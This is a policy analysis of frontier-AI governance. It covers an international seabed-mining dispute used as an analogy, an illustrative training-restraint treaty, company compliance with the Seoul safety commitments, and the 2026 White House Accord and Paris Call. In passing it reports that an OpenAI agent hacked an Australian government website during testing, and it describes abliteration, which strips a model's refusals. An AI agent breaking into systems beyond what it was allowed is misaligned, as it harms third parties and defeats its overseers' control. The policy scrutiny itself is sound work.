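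The company owes the Authority the work and reports in its plan and must obey the Authority's rules. The sponsoring state must ensure that the company complies. The Authority can impose fines for lesser breaches and can suspend or end the contract for a serious and persistent one. Either the company or the Authority can take a dispute to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of 11 judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg.

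No company used that right until June 2026, when NORI and its sister company sued the Authority. The Authority had opened an inquiry into whether the two were breaking their contracts. In a letter of 16 March, it told NORI that the company needed "specific attention" and asked for answers by 31 May. NORI asked for the legal basis for the questions. The chair of the commission running the inquiry replied that the commission was not in session.

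The judges ruled unanimously on NORI's request for urgent protection on 18 July. The Authority had to follow due process, explain its questions and give NORI a reasonable time to answer, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order* (2026). The judges refused NORI's request to halt the inquiry immediately, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) notes. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions* (2026) nevertheless presented the result as a victory. The International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* stressed that the orders left the merits of the claims open.

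UNCLOS bars the Chamber from second-guessing how the Authority uses its discretion. The judges said they would not decide whether NORI had broken its contract, only whether the Authority was treating the company fairly. An AI institute would need the same protection. If judges could replace its view of whether a model is dangerous with their own, companies would have reason to appeal every refusal. A company would still deserve to know what the institute suspected it of and to have a chance to reply.

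Speed would be a bigger problem. NORI filed its case on 5 June, so the interim order took 43 days. The case also slowed the regulator. ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) records that on 29 June the Chamber's president told both sides to do nothing that could frustrate a later order. The Authority thought this instruction so broad that it advised its commission to stop considering NORI's request to extend the contract. Companies that can be sued can usually sue as well, and a rich company's lawsuits can take up much of a small regulator's time.

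### How The Metals Company found another regulator

The inquiry began because The Metals Company was trying to mine without the Authority's permission. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing American agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, including for international waters. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) recounts that the company soon announced it would seek permission through an American subsidiary.

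The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* quotes the American position that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, which states must exercise with reasonable regard for others. A 1980 US statute lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration license American companies to mine there. Critics reply that the International Seabed Authority has exclusive control of the international seabed under customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

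NOAA simplified its procedure in January 2026, and the American subsidiary applied the next day. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the subsidiary asked for about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its earlier plans. This area partly overlaps the areas where NORI and its sister company hold contracts from the Authority. The same corporate group was therefore asking the Authority to renew its rights and NOAA to let it mine some of the same seabed.

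As of November, NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the application. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that certification would only move the application to environmental review, and that a permit would come later. Conservation groups had already sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the same subsidiary, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

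The contracts did little to stop the company. NORI had signed one, but the American subsidiary, a legally separate company, had not. The Authority tried to get around this by asking NORI about "direct or indirect actions", a phrase broad enough to cover helping a sister company. Even if that works, the heaviest penalty is the loss of NORI's contract, which matters less if the United States will license mining of the same nodules.

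The Authority had also given the company a reason to look elsewhere. It began drafting rules for commercial mining in 2014 and had not finished them by mid-2026. The Metals Company says that its two subsidiaries have spent hundreds of millions of dollars expecting a fair system. A company that has to wait indefinitely for permission has less to lose by leaving. An AI institute that took a decade to decide which safeguards were good enough would soon give companies the same reason to leave.

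Still, the company went to court to protect its contracts, which suggests they are worth something to it. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Authority extended a disputed contract at its July meeting. The contract was probably NORI's, which was due to expire that week. No company had yet begun commercial deep-sea mining anywhere. Mining under an American permit could bring lawsuits in other countries, and investors or buyers may prefer minerals whose ownership is undisputed.

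However, Legal 500 lists three more companies that have since applied to NOAA for exploration licences in the same zone. By Alberts and Alegría's count, the areas in that zone that companies have requested or received from the United States already equal about half of what the Authority has designated for mining over 25 years.

The comparison is worrying for AI because the United States, which offered seabed miners another route, is also home to most of the leading AI developers. The Metals Company had to use an American subsidiary to reach a friendlier regulator, but OpenAI or Anthropic would not need one because they are already American companies.

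### A model agreement for frontier training

This agreement is an illustration with invented names and numbers. It combines Intelsat's two texts with changes made in response to the failures of the other arrangements.

Twelve states sign a treaty that creates an institute to approve large training runs. They promise to sell advanced chips only to developers that have signed an operating agreement with the institute, and to enforce its orders through their own courts and regulators. One of the states, Arden, is home to a developer called Larkfield. Larkfield signs because it needs the chips. The main clauses of its operating agreement are:

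1. *Limit.* Larkfield will not train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the EU's AI Act, until the institute has approved its safeguards in writing. The institute can lower the limit after giving reasons and 60 days' notice, or at once in an emergency.
2. *Audit.* Larkfield lists every data centre it owns or rents and reports each month how much computing it has done. Inspectors can enter within 48 hours. They must keep trade secrets confidential, but if Larkfield keeps them out, the arbitrators will presume that it has broken the limit.
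3. *Arbitration.* The institute or any member state can bring a claim before three arbitrators in Geneva. An emergency arbitrator can order a pause within 72 hours. Arden can take part, as Nauru asked to do in Hamburg.
4. *Financial guarantee.* Banks guarantee $4 billion, which they pay to the institute if the arbitrators find a deliberate breach.
5. *Change of ownership.* The agreement covers Larkfield's parent company and everything the parent controls. Nobody can buy Larkfield, or its unreleased models, without signing the agreement first.
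6. *Exit.* Larkfield can leave after two years' notice and must respect the limit until then. If it leaves, Arden has to impose the same limit on it by law or leave the treaty as well.

Suppose Larkfield starts an unapproved run on 200,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations per second. Together they do 2 × 10^20 per second, or about 1.7 × 10^25 per day, so the run reaches the limit after about 58 days. If inspectors discover it on day 30, 28 days remain before it reaches the limit. A tribunal that needed 43 days, as the judges in Hamburg did, would rule about two weeks too late. The emergency arbitrator would issue the order by day 33.

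An arbitrator can order a pause but can't enforce it. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce final arbitral awards under the New York Convention of 1958, but they are less consistent about emergency orders. The treaty therefore has to oblige Arden to enforce the pause. If Arden hesitates, the other members can stop selling chips to Larkfield, but Larkfield can still finish the run on the chips it already has.

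The guarantee should be large enough to make a secret run unprofitable. Suppose the run would earn Larkfield an extra $3 billion and inspectors have a 75% chance of catching it. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught times the guarantee, so the guarantee has to be more than $3 billion / 0.75, or $4 billion. The banks' guarantee is exactly that amount, so cheating would break even, and the institute should ask for a little more. If the chance of detection fell to 50%, the guarantee would have to be more than $6 billion. Better inspections therefore allow a smaller guarantee, which might persuade Larkfield to welcome the inspectors.

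This calculation assumes that Larkfield's directors care only about money and know what the model will earn. If they believed the model would give them a permanent lead over every competitor, no bank could guarantee a sum large enough to deter them. The threat of losing future chips might still deter them, unless the new model made those chips less important.

Larkfield might instead do what The Metals Company did and set up a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty, here called Borland. The ownership clause makes the run a breach wherever it takes place, so the institute can claim the guarantee and the members can cut off chip supplies to the whole group. NORI's contract gave the Authority no comparable power over The Metals Company, NORI's parent. The institute still couldn't send inspectors into Borland, and would have to learn about the run from chip sales, satellite images or an employee.

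The agreement would be weakest if Arden itself stopped supporting it. A new government could leave the treaty, declare AI training a matter for national law and license Larkfield's training run. Larkfield would still owe the institute its two years of compliance, and the banks would still owe the money. But Arden's courts might refuse to enforce either promise, and Arden might order Larkfield to shut out the inspectors. If Arden also designed the chips, there would be little the other members could withhold in response.

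## What did companies pledge at Seoul, and did they keep it?

Twenty real companies have made promises similar to the fictional Larkfield's, but without a contract. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to stop work on any model whose risks they could not keep within limits, and to publish a safety framework setting out those limits by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Nobody could enforce either promise, so the companies' record since then is good evidence of what frontier AI companies do when little more than their reputation is at stake.

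### What the text requires

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a public database of AI policies, has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes:

1. *Managing risk (paragraphs I to V).* Companies assess their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they will stay below them and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one.
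2. *Accountability (paragraph VI).* Companies give named roles and enough resources to the people who carry out the first five promises.
3. *Transparency (paragraphs VII and VIII).* Companies publish how they are doing all this, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part.

The promise to stop, in paragraph IV, covers both developing and deploying a model, but it depends on thresholds that companies set for themselves, and these differ widely. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes the companies' policies side by side in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Meta's thresholds if it would "uniquely"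 enable an attack. If OpenAI and Meta each built a model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and a rival's model could already do the same, OpenAI's model would reach its threshold because no such tool existed in 2021. Meta's might not, because the novice could get the same help elsewhere.

Under Paragraph II, thresholds should align with any relevant international agreement that the company's home government has joined. No treaty yet sets a threshold for frontier AI, so this provision has had no effect. But if the United States joined a restraint agreement, U.S. signatories would already have promised to align their thresholds with it.

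The text has no procedure for dealing with a breach and names nobody to receive a complaint, investigate it or impose a penalty. It also says the companies' approaches "may evolve", provided they publish their reasons.

Governments already had reason to doubt the companies' pledges. Computer Weekly reported that four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, to let the British government test their models before release. It cited a POLITICO report that three of them had not yet done so by late April 2024.

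### The other Seoul texts

People sometimes confuse the companies' commitments with two other documents that came out of the summit on 22 May. Twenty-seven states and the European Union signed one of them, the ministerial statement behind the governments' plan for shared thresholds. According to the UK government, the signatories agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight.

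The Paris summit did not produce shared thresholds, which would have fixed the largest gap in the companies' text. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argues that the summit ignored the Seoul promises entirely. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that companies' safety frameworks were presented in hotels around the city, away from the venue. Governments had asked the companies to meet a deadline but showed little interest in whether they had met it.

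The other document was the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The copy in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) lists 14 companies, plus Cisco, which joined that August. Eight of the 15 had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Meta, Amazon and xAI signed those commitments but not the business pledge. The pledge covers responsible development, help for small firms and fair access to AI. It contains no thresholds and no promise to stop anything. The companies also promised to keep investing in "state-of-the-art AI models", so the pledge is no evidence of restraint.

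### Who published a framework

The 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were:

- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- Canada: Cohere
- China: Zhipu.ai
- France: Mistral AI

MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. They were Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows no update after that date, so the total remains 20.

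METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the signatories' published frameworks, had 11 entries around the time of the Paris summit, counting a draft from xAI. In December 2025 METR listed 12. Nvidia's was the only new one, so the share of signatories with a framework had risen from 55% to 60% in about ten months.

Six companies had published nothing that METR could list: 01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR puts these two in a separate category, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts them as failures and concludes that eight of the 20 companies broke their promise to publish. Counting them as failures seems fair, because neither document deals with severe risks from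 frontier models.

Mistral's missing framework was the most awkward, since the company is French and France was hosting the Paris summit. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford praised the new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI and asked where Mistral's was.

Still, the pledge probably caused some companies to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) says that the Seoul text drew on them. The other nine frameworks came afterwards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. Some companies might have written one anyway, because the European Union was preparing a code of practice that would include the same commitment. But the EU's timetable doesn't explain why so many frameworks appeared in the weeks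 around the Paris summit, which was the pledge's deadline. After that, the remaining companies had little reason to hurry.

METR's list shows only whether a document exists, and METR says inclusion is not an endorsement. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a technology industry watchdog, graded the 16 original signatories on whether their documents did what the companies had promised. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten had left at least one part of the promise unfulfilled, including Meta and xAI, even though both were on METR's list. The grades are one campaigning group's judgment at one moment, and some companies have since revised their frameworks.

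### What the frameworks commit companies to

METR has also recorded what each framework contains. The most important elements for restraint are the conditions under which a company would halt deployment or development, because the Seoul clause covers both. As of December 2025, nine of the 12 frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had both, so 14 of the 20 signatories had not turned the central promise of the Seoul text into company policy.

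The most detailed grading comes from the non-profit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked the scores for consistency.

| Company | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
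|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (before its 2026 revision) | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | 8% |

The median score is 18%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

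The frameworks are strongest on who decides whether a model goes ahead, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. They are much weaker on checking that decision. Seven companies score zero on internal audit, and none of the 12 promises to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause. OpenAI's leadership can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, although its board can reverse the decision.

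SaferAI measured the frameworks against mature industries, and the Seoul text asks for much less, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. The scores also cover only what companies wrote down, so a company that ignored its thorough framework would outscore a careful company with a short one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Rankings also vary with the method. SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which tracks companies' wider conduct, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

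Someone with access to the companies would have to check whether they follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it often remains unclear whether they do, and names Anthropic and G42 as the companies that had promised outside reviews. Anthropic's promise covered only whether it had followed its own procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the required people had signed the required report without asking whether the model was safe.

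### The White House commitments of 2023

The best study of what companies did after making such promises covers eight earlier voluntary commitments to the White House. Fifteen companies made them in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights (the files that hold a trained model) from theft, and labelling AI-generated images and sound. The Seoul text lists all eight as current best practice, and ten companies signed both sets of commitments.

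In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The evidence runs to 31 December 2024.

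The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The companies with the most capable models had the best records, as they mostly do in the SaferAI scores. This is mildly encouraging for a restraint agreement, because their participation would matter most. But they also have the most staff to write public documents, which both studies give credit for.

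Scores varied widely by commitment. Labelling AI-generated images and sound averaged 92%, though many companies got full marks because they made no such models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. Protecting model weights scored lowest, with 11 companies at zero. Wang and colleagues give its average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because no company scored above two thirds, and even if the other five had all scored two thirds, the average would be below 21%.

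Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public and had never promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, both through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. An inspector under a restraint agreement would ask for the kinds of information that companies were least willing to show they had shared.

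The study also doesn't show whether the pledge changed anything. Companies got credit for things they might have done anyway. All of them, for example, reported what their models can do, which helps sell the product. None of the eight commitments required a company to stop developing or releasing a model. The White House record shows how companies handle promises that require little or moderate sacrifice. Giving up a frontier model could require far more, so the 53% average probably overstates how well companies would keep a promise to do that.

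### Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limitations. Google called the release experimental. It published a short card in April and a fuller technical report at the end of that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute.

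The parliamentarians were right that the public got the results late. It is harder to say whether this broke the pledge, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results and doesn't define "deploy". Google could say that an experimental release was not a deployment, even though anyone could use the model. A restraint agreement would need to close these gaps by defining deployment as the moment people outside the company get access and requiring the test report by that day.

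xAI's record is worse. It met the Paris deadline only with a draft, which promised a final version within three months. The final version came out in August 2025, about three months late. In July, between the two, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results.

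xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and that the final framework no longer contained them. Critics of self-set thresholds had feared this would happen. xAI may have had a sound technical reason for the change, such as a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing. If so, it should have published that reason, because companies promised to explain changes to their approach. xAI also dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and changed "would" to "may" in several places.

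Google DeepMind also weakened its framework between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 set one threshold at doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. Version 3.0 replaced that figure with the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. On that evidence, the clause that lets approaches evolve is a weak defence for xAI and Google DeepMind.

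### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic wrote the first framework of this kind in 2023, and it got the best grades from The Midas Project and SaferAI. Version 3 of its policy, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

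Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world may end up more dangerous, because the least careful would then be leading. In the previous version, Anthropic had already said it might lower its own requirements if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because it would then be adding little to the total risk.

Anthropic's new policy, as Semafor described it, conflicts with the Seoul pledge. Suppose that Anthropic is training a model that passes one of its thresholds, its engineers can't find a safeguard that works, and a rival is a month behind. Anthropic would have to stop under paragraph IV of the pledge, but could continue under the new policy.

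Anthropic's best defence is the clause that lets approaches evolve. It applies to all eight paragraphs, including paragraph IV, and requires only transparency and reasons, which Anthropic gave. But the clause is about changing how a company meets the three outcomes, the first of which is managing risk effectively. If a company has judged a model intolerably dangerous and cannot make it safe, continuing to build it is not a different way of managing its risk. If the clause allowed that, any company could cancel any of its Seoul promises by publishing an explanation.

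Another defence is that companies may define their thresholds however they like. The Seoul text allows them to consider the context in which they deploy a model and "other relevant risk factors". Anthropic could set its threshold at a certain amount of risk beyond what rival models already pose. Its model would then stay below the threshold as long as a rival model was almost as dangerous. This is consistent with the definition of a threshold, but not with paragraph II, which refers to severe risks "posed by a model or system". A model that can help a terrorist make a pathogen poses that risk even if another model does too.

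The revision therefore looks inconsistent with paragraph IV. But Anthropic would break the Seoul pledge only by going ahead with a model that it could not keep below its own thresholds, not by announcing that it might. Since nobody has the job under the text of deciding whether a company has broken the pledge, the dispute will probably remain a matter of opinion.

Anthropic made the most serious change and explained it, while xAI and Google DeepMind made smaller changes with little explanation. Anthropic did best on the duty to give reasons, but it did worse on the duty to stop than a company that left vague wording in place. A company that makes vague promises from the start will rarely have to withdraw them in public, which gives companies a reason to make their next pledges vague.

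Anthropic's argument also bears on whether companies should make such promises alone. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and may not make anyone safer. It would have much less reason to withdraw a promise that its rivals also had to keep. Under voluntary commitments, it can't be sure they will keep it, because they can withdraw too.

### China, and the companies that never signed

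China sent representatives to Seoul, but its government signed neither the ministerial statement nor the leaders' Seoul Declaration. Zhipu nevertheless signed the companies' commitments, and MiniMax and 01.ai followed. Supporters of including companies hope for this kind of result, in which companies sign an international text on restraint when their government will not. But none of the three had published a framework by late 2025. Signatories outside China did better, though five of the other 17 had not published one either.

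Language and attention may explain part of the gap. The trackers are Western organisations, and their criticism probably harms a company in Beijing less than one in San Francisco. A Chinese company also has to satisfy Chinese regulators, who may not care whether it keeps a promise to Britain and South Korea.

Of the four leading Chinese developers in 2026, Zhipu had signed at Seoul, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had not. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, made a separate set of voluntary AI Safety Commitments in 2024. They promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to manage risk throughout a model's development and use. These promises are close enough to the Seoul text that the two groups of companies could probably agree on common wording, but they could not show each other that they were complying,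 because neither text provides for inspections.

The next company pledges came at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Frontier developers from India and abroad promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI, and to test their models better in more languages. Both promises are useful, but a company can keep them without delaying a model. The New Delhi pledges set no new deadline for the Seoul signatories that had still not published a framework.

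## What happened in 2026 when companies signed texts with governments?

Six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with the leaders of six states on 9 November. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. Both texts go further than the New Delhi pledges, especially on outside checks, but neither includes the Seoul promise to stop work on a model whose risks a company cannot keep within limits.

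### The White House Accord

The one-page accord is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists those who signed it with Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, so the term here doesn't mean a machine cleverer than people.

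Each company agrees to set up four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes almost in full:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are meant to ensure that models do not hack into technical systems.
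2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agree to meet to set standards and best practices. The text commits the companies but not the government, even though Trump signed it. It does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

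The four layers address a real weakness, because most of the safety frameworks SaferAI graded scored zero on internal audit. An auditor and a board committee would at least give someone outside a company's engineering teams a formal duty to look at results like those xAI did not publish for Grok 4.

The clause on hacking was clearly a response to an incident at OpenAI. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) reports that OpenAI had revealed a week before the accord that its agent hacked into an Australian government website during testing. The clause is the closest the accord comes to restraint. On a strict reading, a company shouldn't run a model that it can't stop from breaking into other people's computers. But the clause describes the purpose of the controls, and the accord has no rule for what a company must do if they fail.

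The outside audit is not fully independent of the company. Business Standard notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors apply common accounting rules and answer to regulators. The accord sets no common rules for AI auditors and does not make them answer to a regulator. Their reports go to the company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them.

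Trump called the accord "morally binding", Infosecurity Magazine reported, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that he also described the approach as "self-policing". The US government has stronger tools, such as the June order that Anthropic obeyed without having signed anything.

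### The December milestones

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and agreed on some. CNA quotes the White House's account of them:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

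The dates make the accord much easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask Meta who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

The auditors, though, are due a month before the minimum standards, so they will start work with no agreed standards to audit against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so a committee that met early would have to judge its company against a draft.

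The wording also softened between September and December. In September the companies agreed to implement controls, but the December deadline only requires them to announce a process for doing so. The only milestone they "aim" to meet, rather than commit to, is the board meeting, which would be the easiest to arrange. "Internal standards" could mean six different standards, each written by the company that has to meet it.

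A company could meet every one of these deadlines without delaying a training run. The deadlines may matter more for how they influence what the government does afterwards. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and Crowell & Moring note that it is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Counting from the announcement, that is 1 February 2027, the day after the last milestone. If several companies have missed their deadlines by then, the force will have a good argument for turning the accord into law.

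### What the Paris Call requires, and of whom

President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The Élysée calls their declaration the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It contains some promises made by everyone together, some made only by policy makers and some made only by developers.

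**All signatories** (governments, researchers and companies) promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework will focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over increasingly autonomous models. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

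This would make models easier to compare, but it would not settle how much risk is too much. OpenAI and Mistral could run identical tests, publish the results and still disagree about which result should stop a release.

The clause with the most potential for restraint is a joint promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". If such an authority set a limit on training, the companies would already have promised to respect it. The promise would add little to a legal limit, which companies have to obey anyway, but more to a standard that a government had recognized without making it compulsory.

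But the clause does not specify whose authorities count when a company trains a model in one country and sells it in another. OpenAI could reasonably assume it means American authorities. In June, according to Crowell & Moring, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Because that system is voluntary, OpenAI may have little to comply with.

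Governments make one firm promise of their own, which is to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for reporting systemic risks. These channels could later help enforce a restraint agreement, because an employee may be the first person who knows about a forbidden training run and is willing to report it.

In the text, governments only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which relays the Élysée's summary, overstates this as a commitment to clarify liability.

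Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, with three qualifiers: "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company whose existing practice is to give outsiders very little access could argue that it already complies.

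Their most specific promise is to put in place "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down models "within their control". It covers training and internal use as well as public release. A rule that applied only after release would not have covered the agent that attacked the Australian website, which did its harm before it was released.

The firms promised to have the means of shutting a model down, but the text lets each company decide whether to use them. BetaKit somewhat overstated this when it reported that the firms had committed to "shutting down their systems when things go awry". The text does not require anyone to test the mechanism, though an automated kill switch had failed seven weeks earlier. The phrase "within their control" excludes copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded.

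Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that someone will remove a model's safeguards, including by abliteration, a technique that alters a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. In the same sentence, they call for preserving the benefits of open-weight development. Mistral and Hugging Face depend on open weights, so a firm duty on this point might have kept some companies from signing. Developers also "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management and real-time monitoring, and promise to be "working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight.

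All the signatories commit to sharing information and early warnings, but the declaration becomes vaguer about this commitment as it goes on. They "recognize the value" of stronger incident reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They call for "tangible and immediate results" on verification and other matters, but the declaration sets no dates and doesn't provide for inspectors.

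The differences from the accord are easiest to see side by side:

| Subject | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Companies implement them | Developers "recognize the importance" of risk management |
| Outside evaluation | An auditor or evaluator for each company | Support for evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Board oversight | An independent committee | "Independent oversight", in no set form |
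| Shutdown mechanisms | Not mentioned | Yes, including in training and internal use |
| Publication | No duty | Capabilities, limitations, known risks and non-sensitive findings |
| Shared risk limits | None | None |
| Deadlines | Added in December | None |
| Penalties | None | None |

The accord is better on who inside a company must check its models, and the Paris Call is better on what the public learns. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, so they might have to publish part of what their new auditors find if the phrase "our evaluations" in the Paris text covers the auditors' work.

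### Who signed the Paris Call

Reports disagree on the number of signatories. The Canadian prime minister's office, as Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) relays, named six states and ten companies:

- States: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia

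Four civil-society groups also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri. The Dutch government instead lists nine states and nine companies. Its list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI.

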